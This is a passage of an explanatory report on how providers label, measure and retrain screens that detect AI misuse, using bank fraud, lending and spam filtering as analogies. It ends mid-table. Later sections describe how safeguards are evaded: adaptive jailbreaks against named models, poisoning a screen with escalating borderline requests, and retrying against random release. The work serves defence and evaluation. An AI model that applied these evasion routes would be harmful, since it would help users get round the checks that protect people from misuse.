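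Approved users still face restrictions. Blue members get fewer refusals from two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. When OpenAI launched the programme, it specified that approved users may not use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. The screen also keeps running, and may block a request that looks offensive or too ambiguous, or send it to a fallback model.

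Verification shows who someone is, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do. A verified security professional can still misuse their access, or unknowingly work for a criminal. However, a verified user who breaks the rules has more to lose than an anonymous one. If the provider keeps a record of whose approval it withdrew, that person can't return just by verifying a new phone number.

Honest members can lose access too. OpenAI removed some people from the Blue tier because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or tell applicants which part they failed.

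## Training and measuring a screen when the truth arrives late or never

An AI provider needs labels to find out whether it blocks, bans or reports the right people. Banks get most of their labels from customers who dispute payments, but AI providers don't have that source.

### From a disputed payment to a label

Visa's guide for merchants (2023) describes the steps of a dispute. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. The bank sends the dispute to the merchant's card processor, which forwards it to the merchant. The merchant can accept the loss or contest it with evidence, such as records showing that the same device made earlier purchases that nobody reported as fraud. A payment the bank takes back this way is called a chargeback, and the bank can train its classifier on it as an example of fraud.

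Some of these labels are wrong. Visa lists customers not recognizing the merchant's name on their statement as a common cause of fraud disputes over online purchases. The CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, allows a card issuer to credit a disputed charge without investigating it, and the credit creates no presumption that anything was wrong. A bank that counted every credit as fraud would be training its classifier on some honest purchases mislabeled as fraud.

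The labels also arrive late. An American cardholder has 60 days to write to the bank after it sends the first statement showing the charge, according to *What do I do if I dispute a charge*, a page from the OCC, the national bank regulator. The bank then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to correct an error. Since a payment can be a month old when the statement goes out, about six months can pass between the payment and the bank's decision.

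Most disputes move faster. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay for payments that Ant International, a payments company, handled in April and May 2026. Of the chargebacks on record by late October, 64% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120. The total may level off there partly because Visa gives banks 120 days to raise a fraud dispute, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*. Fraud that a victim notices later may never appear in the data.

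A bank that waits for disputes gets no confirmation that a payment was honest, so it treats a payment as genuine once enough time has passed without a complaint. If Ant did this after 30 days, it would mislabel about 36% of the payments that customers eventually disputed. Assuming the flagged payments had gone through, a screen whose flags were right half the time would then appear right only about a third of the time.

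Some fraud never gets a label. In an Office for National Statistics survey for England and Wales, released in March 2026, 72% of people said they regularly checked the transactions on their bank statements. The others could easily miss a small theft, and 70% of fraud victims who lost money lost less than £250. The survey estimated 4.2 million frauds in a year, while Action Fraud, the public reporting service at the time, recorded about 299,000. Banks presumably hear about many more, because victims of bank and card fraud got all their money back in 85% of cases. The survey gives an independent estimate of how much fraud official records leave out, but it can't include thefts that victims never noticed.

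### What a delay costs

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 fraudulent payments a day and a bank's screen stops 90% of them. The criminals then change method, and recall falls to 50%. The bank now misses 500 frauds a day instead of 100. Suppose that it learns only from disputes, that every dispute takes 60 days, and that it doesn't investigate the payments it blocks. By the time the first labelled case of the new method arrives, 24,000 extra frauds have gone through:

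(500 − 100) × 60 = 24,000

The bank still has to collect enough cases to retrain the classifier, which takes longer. Meanwhile its reports would still show 90% recall, because the latest payments with settled labels were made before the change.

Real delays vary, so some labels arrive early, which helps. If disputes followed Ant's pattern and customers eventually reported every fraud, the bank would have at least 9,600 labelled cases of the new method by day 60. But a few quick labels can be more useful than many late ones, because if investigators could identify the method within three days, only 1,200 extra frauds would get through first.

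### Learning from quick and slow labels

Card companies get a few labels quickly because their investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards, ask about recent payments, and record which were fraudulent. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how to combine these labels with the much larger number that arrive later.

Simply pooling the two kinds of label works badly, because the few checked payments disappear among the many others. The checked payments are also unusual, since the classifier chose them for looking suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on the investigators' findings and another on older payments whose labels had settled. They combined the two scores:

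P(fraud) = α × P_quick + (1 − α) × P_slow

Here P_quick is the fraud probability from the classifier trained on recent checks, P_slow is the fraud probability from the other classifier, and α is the weight on P_quick. The researchers set α to 0.5, so a payment that scores 0.9 on one classifier and 0.3 on the other gets 0.6 and ranks below a payment that scores 0.7 on both. They also tried adjusting α every day according to which classifier had recently done better, but a plain average worked just as well.

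They tested this on two sets of online card payments by European customers, 21.8 million from 2013–14 and 54.8 million from 2014–15. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. In the simulation, investigators could check 100 cards a day, and all other labels arrived after a week. The table shows how many of the 100 cards had been used fraudulently, and the AUC across all payments, including the ones nobody would check.

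| What the classifier learned from | Defrauded cards per 100 checked, 2013–14 | Defrauded cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and slow labels, in two classifiers | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Quick labels only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| Correct labels for every payment, with no delay | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |
| Quick and slow labels, in one classifier | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Slow labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |

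The two-classifier system found more defrauded cards than a classifier trained on immediate, correct labels for every payment, which no bank could have. Most of that ideal classifier's training examples were ordinary purchases, so it became better at ranking payments overall but worse at picking the 100 most suspicious cards. For an AI provider, a first-tier classifier that scans all traffic needs a good overall ranking, while a classifier that fills a reviewer's queue needs to get the top of the list right.

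The researchers repeated the test with a 15-day delay. On the 2014–15 payments, a classifier they never updated found 23 defrauded cards per 100. Regular retraining on the late labels raised this only to 24, while immediate labels for the same number of days raised it to 31. The two-classifier system reached 38.

The simulation was easier than real conditions in one way, since Ant was still waiting for about a third of its chargebacks after a month. It also treated unreported fraud as honest payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) kept the basic design of two classifiers and their weighted average.

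A newer approach needs fewer labels for training. Han and colleagues first trained a model on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories, having it match the earlier part of each history to a summary of what the customer did next. They then trained it further on labelled fraud. With 76 fraud examples from Ant's digital wallet business, it caught 28% of fraud while intervening on 0.5% of payments. A model of the same design without the first stage caught 10%, even with all 732 examples.

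AI providers have plenty of unlabelled conversations and could try something similar, but this would not give them a way to measure the result. Han and colleagues trained on only 76 frauds, but they used 807 to choose between versions of the model and 3,336 to test it. A recall of 80% measured on 76 cases has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points on 3,336.

### Why AI misuse has no chargeback

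A cardholder can see a fraudulent payment on a statement and usually gets the money back by calling the bank. Someone who loses money to a phishing email can't tell whether a model wrote it, and would gain nothing by reporting it to the company that made the model. The closest equivalent to a chargeback is a complaint from a customer who was billed for a thief's use of their stolen API key. The complaint shows that someone misused the account, but not what the thief did with the model's answers.

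Harm can also come long after the conversation, as in Tumbler Ridge, where eight months passed between the flag and the shooting. Delays can be even longer in other fields. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) finds gaps of up to 16 years between the year a company committed fraud and the year regulators announced it. The researchers trust a "non-fraud" label only after it has stood for at least eight years. An AI provider using that standard would replace its models and its screen many times before it could label a conversation innocent.

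A bank can treat an uncontested payment as genuine because most fraud victims complain. If an AI provider treated every request that drew no complaint as innocent, it would mislabel nearly all the misuse its screen missed, and the next version of the screen would learn to let similar requests through.

Providers therefore use substitute labels. Some record whether a request broke the provider's policy, and others record whether anyone came to harm. A bored teenager who asks for a bomb recipe breaks the policy but may hurt no one. The man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question any sensible policy would allow.

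### Human reviewers and model graders

Human reviewers mostly judge whether a conversation broke the policy. They may also try to judge what the user intended, but they have little to go on beyond the text and the account's history. Experienced people can disagree, as OpenAI's staff reportedly did over whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. Having several people label the same conversation shows how often they agree, but they may all lack the same fact, such as whether a user who asks for an exploit has permission to test the system.

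Time is the other constraint. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a paper about abuse by coordinated groups, says that reliable labels for fraud in general take weeks to months to arrive, and that investigators can cover only some of the cases. The problem is worse when misuse is rare. In the earlier invented example, 100 of a service's 10 million daily conversations were malicious. Reviewers reading at random would have to get through about a million conversations to find ten malicious ones. At one minute per conversation, that would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

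Reading mostly flagged conversations is much more efficient, but it can't show what the screen missed. Suppose the screen catches 95 malicious conversations in a day, and reviewers then read 10,000 of the roughly 10 million unflagged ones and find none that are malicious. That result is still statistically consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 missed conversations, so the screen's recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. If the reviewers did find one malicious conversation in the sample, it would represent about 1,000 missed ones, so a single doubtful verdict could drastically change the estimate.

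Language models can review far more conversations than people can. A model used as a grader also measures compliance with policy, as described in its instructions. People can check what it flags and remove the false positives, but its misses are as hard to find as the screen's. The grader and the screen are likely to miss many of the same conversations, because the screen is often a similar model. If a grader identifies 80 of 100 malicious conversations, and the screen flags 76 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the screen's recall is 95% when measured against the grader's labels, but its true recall is 76%.

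Such misses are common on difficult material. Even OpenAI's monitor, in which a reasoning model makes the final judgement, missed about a fifth of the cybersecurity cases in the company's own test set. A grader's labels also have to suit their purpose. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, flags on agents that had refused a harmful task were wrong as labels of harm, but many would correctly identify attempted misuse.

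Graders are still useful for comparisons. If the same grader judges two versions of a screen on the same conversations, some of its errors affect both equally. But if a provider trains a screen on a grader's labels and then tests it with the same grader, the test measures how well the screen imitates the grader.

### Investigations, tips and staged attacks

Threat investigations come closer to real intent and sometimes to real harm. An investigator can link an account to a known criminal group, or find the stolen data. A confirmed case also yields many labels at once. When card investigators find a defrauded card, they go through its other recent payments. An AI provider can likewise review everything a weapons programme asked its model. It can then count how many harmful requests the screen stopped and measure how long the screen took to raise its first flag. Reviewers still have to judge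 each request separately, because some will be harmless, such as requests for help with spreadsheets.

Investigations give few labels, though, and nearly all of them are for guilty users. Investigators are also more likely to find groups that are large, careless or already familiar to them. A screen might catch 90% of the requests from such groups and almost none from a careful person working alone. An investigation that finds nothing doesn't prove that the user was innocent.

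Tips from the police, journalists and other companies can start from harm that has already happened, which makes them the closest substitute for a chargeback. For a tip to become a label, someone has to find out that the offender used a model, identify the account, and reach the provider while it still has the records. Many cases will fail at one of these steps, and those that succeed over-represent offenders who were caught and whose devices the police searched. Tips can also be false, like the votes that spammers cast for their own messages.

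The number of tips is a poor guide to the amount of misuse. Reports of fraud that UK Finance passed to the police rose substantially between 2022 and 2024. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* attributes this to a drive to share more information, and describes an equal rise in fraud itself as unlikely. An AI company could see a similar jump in tips after agreeing to exchange them with competitors.

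With staged attacks, the provider knows the right label in advance because its own testers wrote the requests. A provider could send 100 of them through the live system every day and notice within hours if the screen stopped catching them. This would have exposed the fall from 90% to 50% in the invented bank example, but only if the testers had already thought of the criminals' new method. Staged attacks measure whether the screen stops forbidden requests, but they can't show how common real misuse is, how many innocent users the screen flags, or whether a request that got through would have helped anyone do harm.

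### Early warnings that need no labels

A provider can watch for changes in its data without knowing which cases are malicious. It can compare this week's scores with last month's, or track how many conversations the screen flags. If a new kind of request starts getting borderline scores, reviewers know to examine those requests.

This works poorly when the attackers are few. The first stage of the screen in the earlier example flagged about 5,095 conversations a day, of which 95 were malicious. If attackers changed their wording and recall fell from 95% to 50%, the daily total would drop by about 45, or just under 1%, while chance alone would often move it by 70. Over a month, the drop could be distinguished from chance variation, but not from ordinary changes in traffic. The start of a school term could easily change the number of biology questions by more than 1%.

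A large shift in scores may also be harmless. A new coding product would bring in many programmers and change the average score without making the screen less accurate. Conversely, monitoring scores can't detect drift caused by a change in the provider's own policy, because the requests and their scores stay the same.

Another quick measure is the share of flags that investigators confirm, which requires only the labels that arrive fast. In the 2014–15 card data, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that this share peaked in February 2015, the month with the most defrauded cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. Much of the change came from changes in the amount of fraud, so a fall in the share is weak evidence that a classifier has become worse. The measure also leaves out everything the screen failed to flag.

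Banks can estimate their final losses from early disputes. If 64% of chargebacks usually arrive within 30 days, a bank that has received 640 by then can expect about 1,000 in total. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring such systems before the labels are complete, warns that the estimate fails if customers start reporting faster or slower, or if the early cases are unlike the late ones. Ant's figures suggest that the error from changes in reporting speed can be small. By day 30, 65.4% of the chargebacks on April payments had arrived, compared with 63.0% of those on May payments, so April's pattern would have underestimated May's total by about 4%. Differences between early and late cases are a more serious problem for scams whose victims take years to realize what has happened.

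An AI provider can't make this calculation for most misuse. To know what share of reports usually comes early, it would need past cases in which it eventually learned the full total.

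## When a screen learns from its own decisions

A screen's decisions affect which labels its operator can collect. After a bank blocks a payment, no cardholder will dispute it, so the bank can't find out whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, warns merchants in its documentation that they can't know which blocked charges would have proved fraudulent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant would miss trial or commit another crime if released, but it can check the prediction only for defendants it releases.

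An AI provider has two gaps of this kind. If it refuses a request, it never sees what the user would have done with the answer. If it answers, usually nobody reviews the conversation, and it is counted as innocent in the training data. The second gap is the larger one, because reviewers mainly read what the screen has flagged. Banks mostly lack labels for the payments they blocked, since customers check the payments that went through.

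### Lenders and the applicants they rejected

Lenders have the same problem as banks, since they see repayment only from applicants they accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training only on accepted cases the naive solution. According to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), the missing outcomes distort both the training and the evaluation of a credit model. For example, a lender may reject people with court judgments for debt even when its model would accept them. Suppose it makes exceptions only for those with unusually good explanations. A model trained on these exceptions could learn that court judgments are harmless, and a test on other accepted applicants would seem to confirm it.

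Some lenders guess the missing labels, a practice called reject inference. In the self-learning method, a lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label some rejected ones, and trains again on both. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that an adjusted version outperformed earlier strategies on real credit data. But the added labels still come from a model trained without any actual outcomes for rejected applicants.

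Another approach is to give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. If a lender rejected everyone of a certain type, it has no similar borrowers to give more weight to. The paper suggests using experts' consistent decisions in place of the missing outcomes, though a model trained this way will also learn any mistake the experts share.

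Disagreement between decision-makers can help too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that a lenient loan officer accepts some people whom a strict one would reject. An AI provider could compare strict and lenient reviewers if it assigned suspicious accounts to them at random. The accounts that lenient reviewers left open would show what some of the users suspended by strict reviewers might have done. The comparison can't reveal anything about accounts that every reviewer would suspend.

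### Reviewing where past reviews found misuse

A skew in past detections can also persist because misuse in unreviewed traffic goes uncounted. In an invented example, two groups of users, A and B, each misuse a service in 1% of their conversations. The provider can review 1,000 conversations a month and divides the reviews between the groups in proportion to past detections, which happen to be split 60 to 40. On average, reviewers find six malicious conversations among 600 from group A and four among 400 from group B. The new detections are also split 60 to 40, so on average the skew never corrects itself.

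Chance can make this worse, because there is about a 2% probability that the first 400 reviews of group B produce no detections. If the provider allocates reviews using only the latest month's detections, group B would get no further reviews, produce no detections and disappear from the data. If the provider instead sends every review to the group with more detections, group B disappears immediately.

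*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour represents a neighbourhood. Every day, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes future visits there more likely.

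When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the correct share of visits for each is 50%. The police never learn this, because the long-run share is random. It follows a beta distribution determined by the starting numbers of balls. With six balls for one neighbourhood and four for the other, there is a 95% chance that the first neighbourhood's share settles between 30% and 86%.

When the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets all the visits, though this can take a very long time. Starting from large, equal counts, the busier neighbourhood's records would typically have to grow about 30-billion-fold before it received 90% of visits. A system that discards old records drifts much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.36 drug incidents a day, giving each record a 1% chance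 of being removed after every round. The correct policy would send 61% of patrols to the first neighbourhood, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

Their correction is to discard more of the discoveries from places that police visit more often. If 90% of visits go to one neighbourhood, the system drops 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the AI example, the provider would keep 40% of group A's six detections and 60% of group B's four, or 2.4 from each on average. It could also keep every detection and divide by the number of reviews:

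6 / 600 = 4 / 400 = 1%

This second method is a form of Horvitz-Thompson estimation, which weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of being observed. Either method works only if both groups still get some reviews. In the Oakland simulation, the correction brought patrols back to roughly the right split.

Reports from residents also reduce the skew, because they don't depend on where police go. If residents' reports and police discoveries had equal weight, the researchers' formula would give the busier Oakland neighbourhood 66% of patrols, still above the correct 61%. This assumes that residents report crime equally readily everywhere, and the researchers warn that their correction may fail otherwise. Outside tips could reduce the skew for an AI provider in the same way, though they are few and unrepresentative. While any skew remains, innocent people in the over-reviewed group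 face more scrutiny.

### Letting a few blocked payments through

Banks and payment companies can recover the missing outcomes by occasionally allowing payments they would normally block. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains why Stripe started doing this. Stripe had trained a fraud model on payments from 2013 and begun blocking payments that scored above 50 out of 100. A new model trained the same way a year later performed much worse.

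The old model had been blocking the fraud it detected, which left the new one with too few examples of fraud to learn from. Manapat said that adaptation by fraudsters did not explain such a large drop. The abstract of another Stripe talk, at PyData, warns that models trained on such data would "forget" how to detect fraud. A retrained screen can therefore lose accuracy even if its opponents don't change their behaviour.

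Manapat gives a made-up example of the remedy, in which Stripe releases a random 5% of payments scoring above 50.

| | Payments | Outcomes observed | Frauds observed | Estimated total frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50, all allowed | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50, 5% allowed | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 payments, so the 4,000 observed frauds represent 80,000. The model's estimated recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%, and its precision is 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. In training the next model, Stripe would also count each released payment 20 times. More generally, if payment i had a probability pᵢ of going through, then

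estimated number of frauds = Σ 1/pᵢ, summed over the frauds observed

The estimate costs money because Stripe has to let through 4,000 frauds it would otherwise have stopped. At the average British loss of £132 per remote purchase fraud, they would cost about £528,000. Manapat recommends lowering the chance of release as the score rises. Payments just above the threshold are the most informative, while the most obvious frauds might be released only once in 1,000 or 10,000 times. A company can then set a monthly budget for deliberate losses and use the same records to compare any number of new models and thresholds.

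Very rare releases make the estimates unstable. If 20,000 frauds a month each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release, an average of two a month would get through. In about one month in seven, none would, and the estimate for that group would be zero. Stripe's first graphs of its precision and recall jumped whenever one heavily weighted payment entered or left the 90-day measurement period. Manapat also warns that a thief whose card fails will try again, so a company should release or block all the payments in one checkout session together.

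### Safer ways to check an AI screen

Random release would be indefensible for requests that could enable mass harm, because an AI provider can't take back instructions for making a pathogen the way a bank can refund a stolen £132. Attackers could also exploit the randomness by retrying. If each attempt had a 5% chance of release, someone who tried 59 times would have a 95% chance of getting an answer. Making one random decision per account would only encourage them to open more accounts. The provider would also learn less from random release than a bank does, since it gets no chargebacks.

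A provider can learn something from blocked requests without answering them. Reviewers can read a random sample to see how many broke the policy. The provider can also have the model write the withheld answers in isolation and grade how dangerous they are. These checks reveal mistaken refusals, but not what the users would have done with the answers.

The provider can review random samples of unflagged traffic. Sampling works well for measuring unnecessary refusals, because innocent conversations are plentiful. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. But random samples measure recall poorly, because so few conversations are malicious.

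Concentrating reviews on conversations just below the threshold helps only partly. Suppose reviewers read one in ten of these and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each malicious conversation found among the rest would represent 10,000 in the estimate, compared with ten for each one found near the threshold, so a single find could account for most of the estimate. Random review is still worth doing because it can expose near misses and unfamiliar kinds of misuse, and it keeps every group in the data.

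Running a new classifier silently beside the old one is safer, since it changes nothing for users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long trial of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, ending on 1 January 2026. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. A silent trial gives reviewers a short list of cases on which the classifiers disagree, which may include misuse the old one missed. But it can't reveal misuse that both classifiers miss, or how attackers will respond once the new one starts blocking them. If the old classifier cuts off a conversation, the new one can't be tested on how it would have continued.

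Random release is reasonable for misuse that does little harm and is easy to stop, such as writing bulk advertising. A provider could let a random 5% of suspected spam accounts continue, then check what they did over the next month. Some would turn out to be shops writing newsletters. The results would help the provider adjust its spam screen, but it should not use them to estimate the accuracy of its weapons screen, because the users and requests are different.

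### Attackers who corrupt the training data

Opponents can also deliberately corrupt a screen's training data, an attack called poisoning. The simplest way is to supply false labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that advanced spammer groups regularly marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

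Bursztein recommends limiting how much training data any small group of users can contribute. He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a trusted set of attacks and normal messages. He doesn't report how much each defence helped. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the accounts casting false votes. Using four months of data from a large webmail provider, they grouped similar accounts and identified 1.1 million that spammers might have hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

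Poisoning can work even when every label is correct. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes an attack that fills spam with tens of thousands of ordinary words. A filter trained on these messages starts to associate ordinary words with spam and flags legitimate mail, until users switch it off. The researchers tested the attack in 2008 on SpamBayes, a filter based partly on Graham's ideas. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

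Their best defence tested each new message before using it for training. They trained small filters with and without the message, and rejected the message if including it made the filter much worse at classifying known mail. In a small trial, this caught every attack message of this kind and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against a targeted attack, in which the spam contains words from one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, because the damage becomes visible only when that email arrives. A second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds automatically. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but left almost all the spam classified as "unsure".

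*Fraud Detection Under Siege*, a 2023 Politecnico di Milano study by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, tested a slower attack on bank fraud detectors. It used about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, including artificial frauds. A simulated thief controlled 30 customers' accounts and built an imitation of the bank's detector to find transfers that looked normal. When a fraudulent transfer got through, the bank recorded it as legitimate and later retrained its detector on it. The thief then tried larger amounts. Over two months, a thief with limited or no knowledge of the detector stole between €42,000 and €388,000 on average, depending on the detector and strategy.

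To defend against this, the researchers created their own disguised frauds. They took genuine transfers and kept the amount and time, which a thief can imitate, but changed details such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. They then added the disguised frauds that fooled the detector to the training data, labelled as fraud. The table shows the average amount stolen, in thousands of euros, across three attack strategies.

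| Type of detector | Thief knows nothing about it: no defence | With defence | Thief knows everything about it: no defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Random forest with anomaly detector | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

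The defence reduced average losses for every detector, but by very different amounts. In one test of the last detector in the table, the thief stole 32% more with the defence than without it. False positives also rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. Two existing defences did not consistently help. One looked for unusual transfers in the training data, but the thief had designed the frauds to look normal. The other, a form of adversarial training developed for image recognition, prepared the detector for a different kind of disguise from the one the thief used.

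Most of the improvement came from stopping the thief's first attempts. Once a fraud had entered the training data, the thief's behaviour stood out less, and the detector was less able to catch later frauds. The attacker and the defender used data from the same bank, which may have made the imitation detector unrealistically good.

An AI provider that counts unreviewed conversations as innocent is open to the same attack. A user could make borderline requests that pass the screen, wait for the provider to retrain the screen on them, and then ask for slightly more. The provider could copy the Milan defence by turning innocent conversations into disguised misuse and training on those the screen misses. But Paladini and colleagues assumed that the bank's training data was clean before the attack began, because experts had inspected it. A provider with years of mostly unreviewed conversations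 can't assume that. It would need a smaller, fully reviewed collection to retrain from if it discovered that someone had been poisoning the rest.

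## Testing whether a screen for AI misuse loses accuracy under attack

Random samples of live traffic reveal little about missed misuse, so most public evidence of how well these screens resist attackers comes from red-teaming, in which a company hires or invites people to attack its system and report what gets through. The results depend heavily on whether testers can change their approach after a refusal.

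### Why a fixed test set misses attackers who adapt

A score on a fixed test set is an average over attacks that somebody has already collected, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a provider's screen stops 999 of 1,000 old jailbreaks. If the remaining one works on any request, the screen scores 99.9% but gives no protection against anyone who knows that jailbreak. The provider can block it and raise the score to 100%, but still won't know how well the screen stops jailbreaks outside the set.

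Two outside tests of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards show the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that both used the final launch version. One tester sent harmful requests with and without 30 published jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The other tester was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its experts developed their own attacks, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws.

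*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern with automated attackers. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. The study covered 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a panel of three AI models voted on every apparent success.

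A test can take adaptation into account. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attackers that could read the model's answers and adjust their strategy. It gave them a budget of n attempts, and Astra passed only if it withheld unsafe help every time. If each attempt had an independent probability q of succeeding, then

probability of resisting all n attempts = (1 − q)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, a model that stops 99% of them would stop 10 in a row about 90% of the time, but 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than these figures predict. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on this test, which left out the surrounding classifiers.

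Fixed tests can check that old repairs still hold, but they stop being informative once every new version gets top marks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model's classifiers had reached that point on a test of harmful cybersecurity requests. Anthropic also runs an adaptive test, in which an automated attacker tries to get the model to complete harmful tasks. When it replaced some of the tasks, it ran the revised test on older models too, because otherwise a different score could have come from either better safeguards or different tasks.

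### What to measure instead

One useful measure is how long skilled attackers need to find a universal jailbreak, because it estimates the effort an attack would take. The UK institute tracks this. The British government's summary of its findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that safeguards are improving but that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. Anthropic set a similar goal for Fable 5's classifiers, which it expected to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

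Hours of testing mean little, however, unless we also know the testers' skill, tools and goal. A public competition to break safeguards very similar to Fable 5's drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, but produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. The UK institute's experts needed only hours to get answers to individual questions. The competitors had the harder goal of completing whole tasks, and they couldn't fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

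The second thing to record is how much the jailbreak worsens the model's answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found a much more dangerous jailbreak that barely affected the model's performance on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

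Testers should also record how long a repair takes and how it affects innocent users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a repair made under unusual pressure. Soon after the model's launch on 9 June, Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, which they had used to get the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a weakness. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

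The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The repair took less than three weeks. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier would stop a new one.

Finally, testers should check whether similar failures recur. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, had a way past an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The company needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Anthropic's changes had therefore made the attack harder without removing the underlying weakness.

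These measures all require agreement on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic and several other companies have since drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it.

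Under this scale, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have scored as severe before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. A provider's severity scores could therefore fall even if its screen had not improved.

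### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In Anthropic's tests, the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The company also challenged the public to break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

Further testing showed that attackers could get disguised harmful material past the classifiers, which judged requests and answers separately. Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, judges each answer together with the request that led to it. In tests with human attackers, this change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more computation.

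To save compute, Anthropic added a lightweight first stage that checks the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The second stage combines that classifier's output with further evidence from the model's internal activity.

| | First version, 2025 | Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
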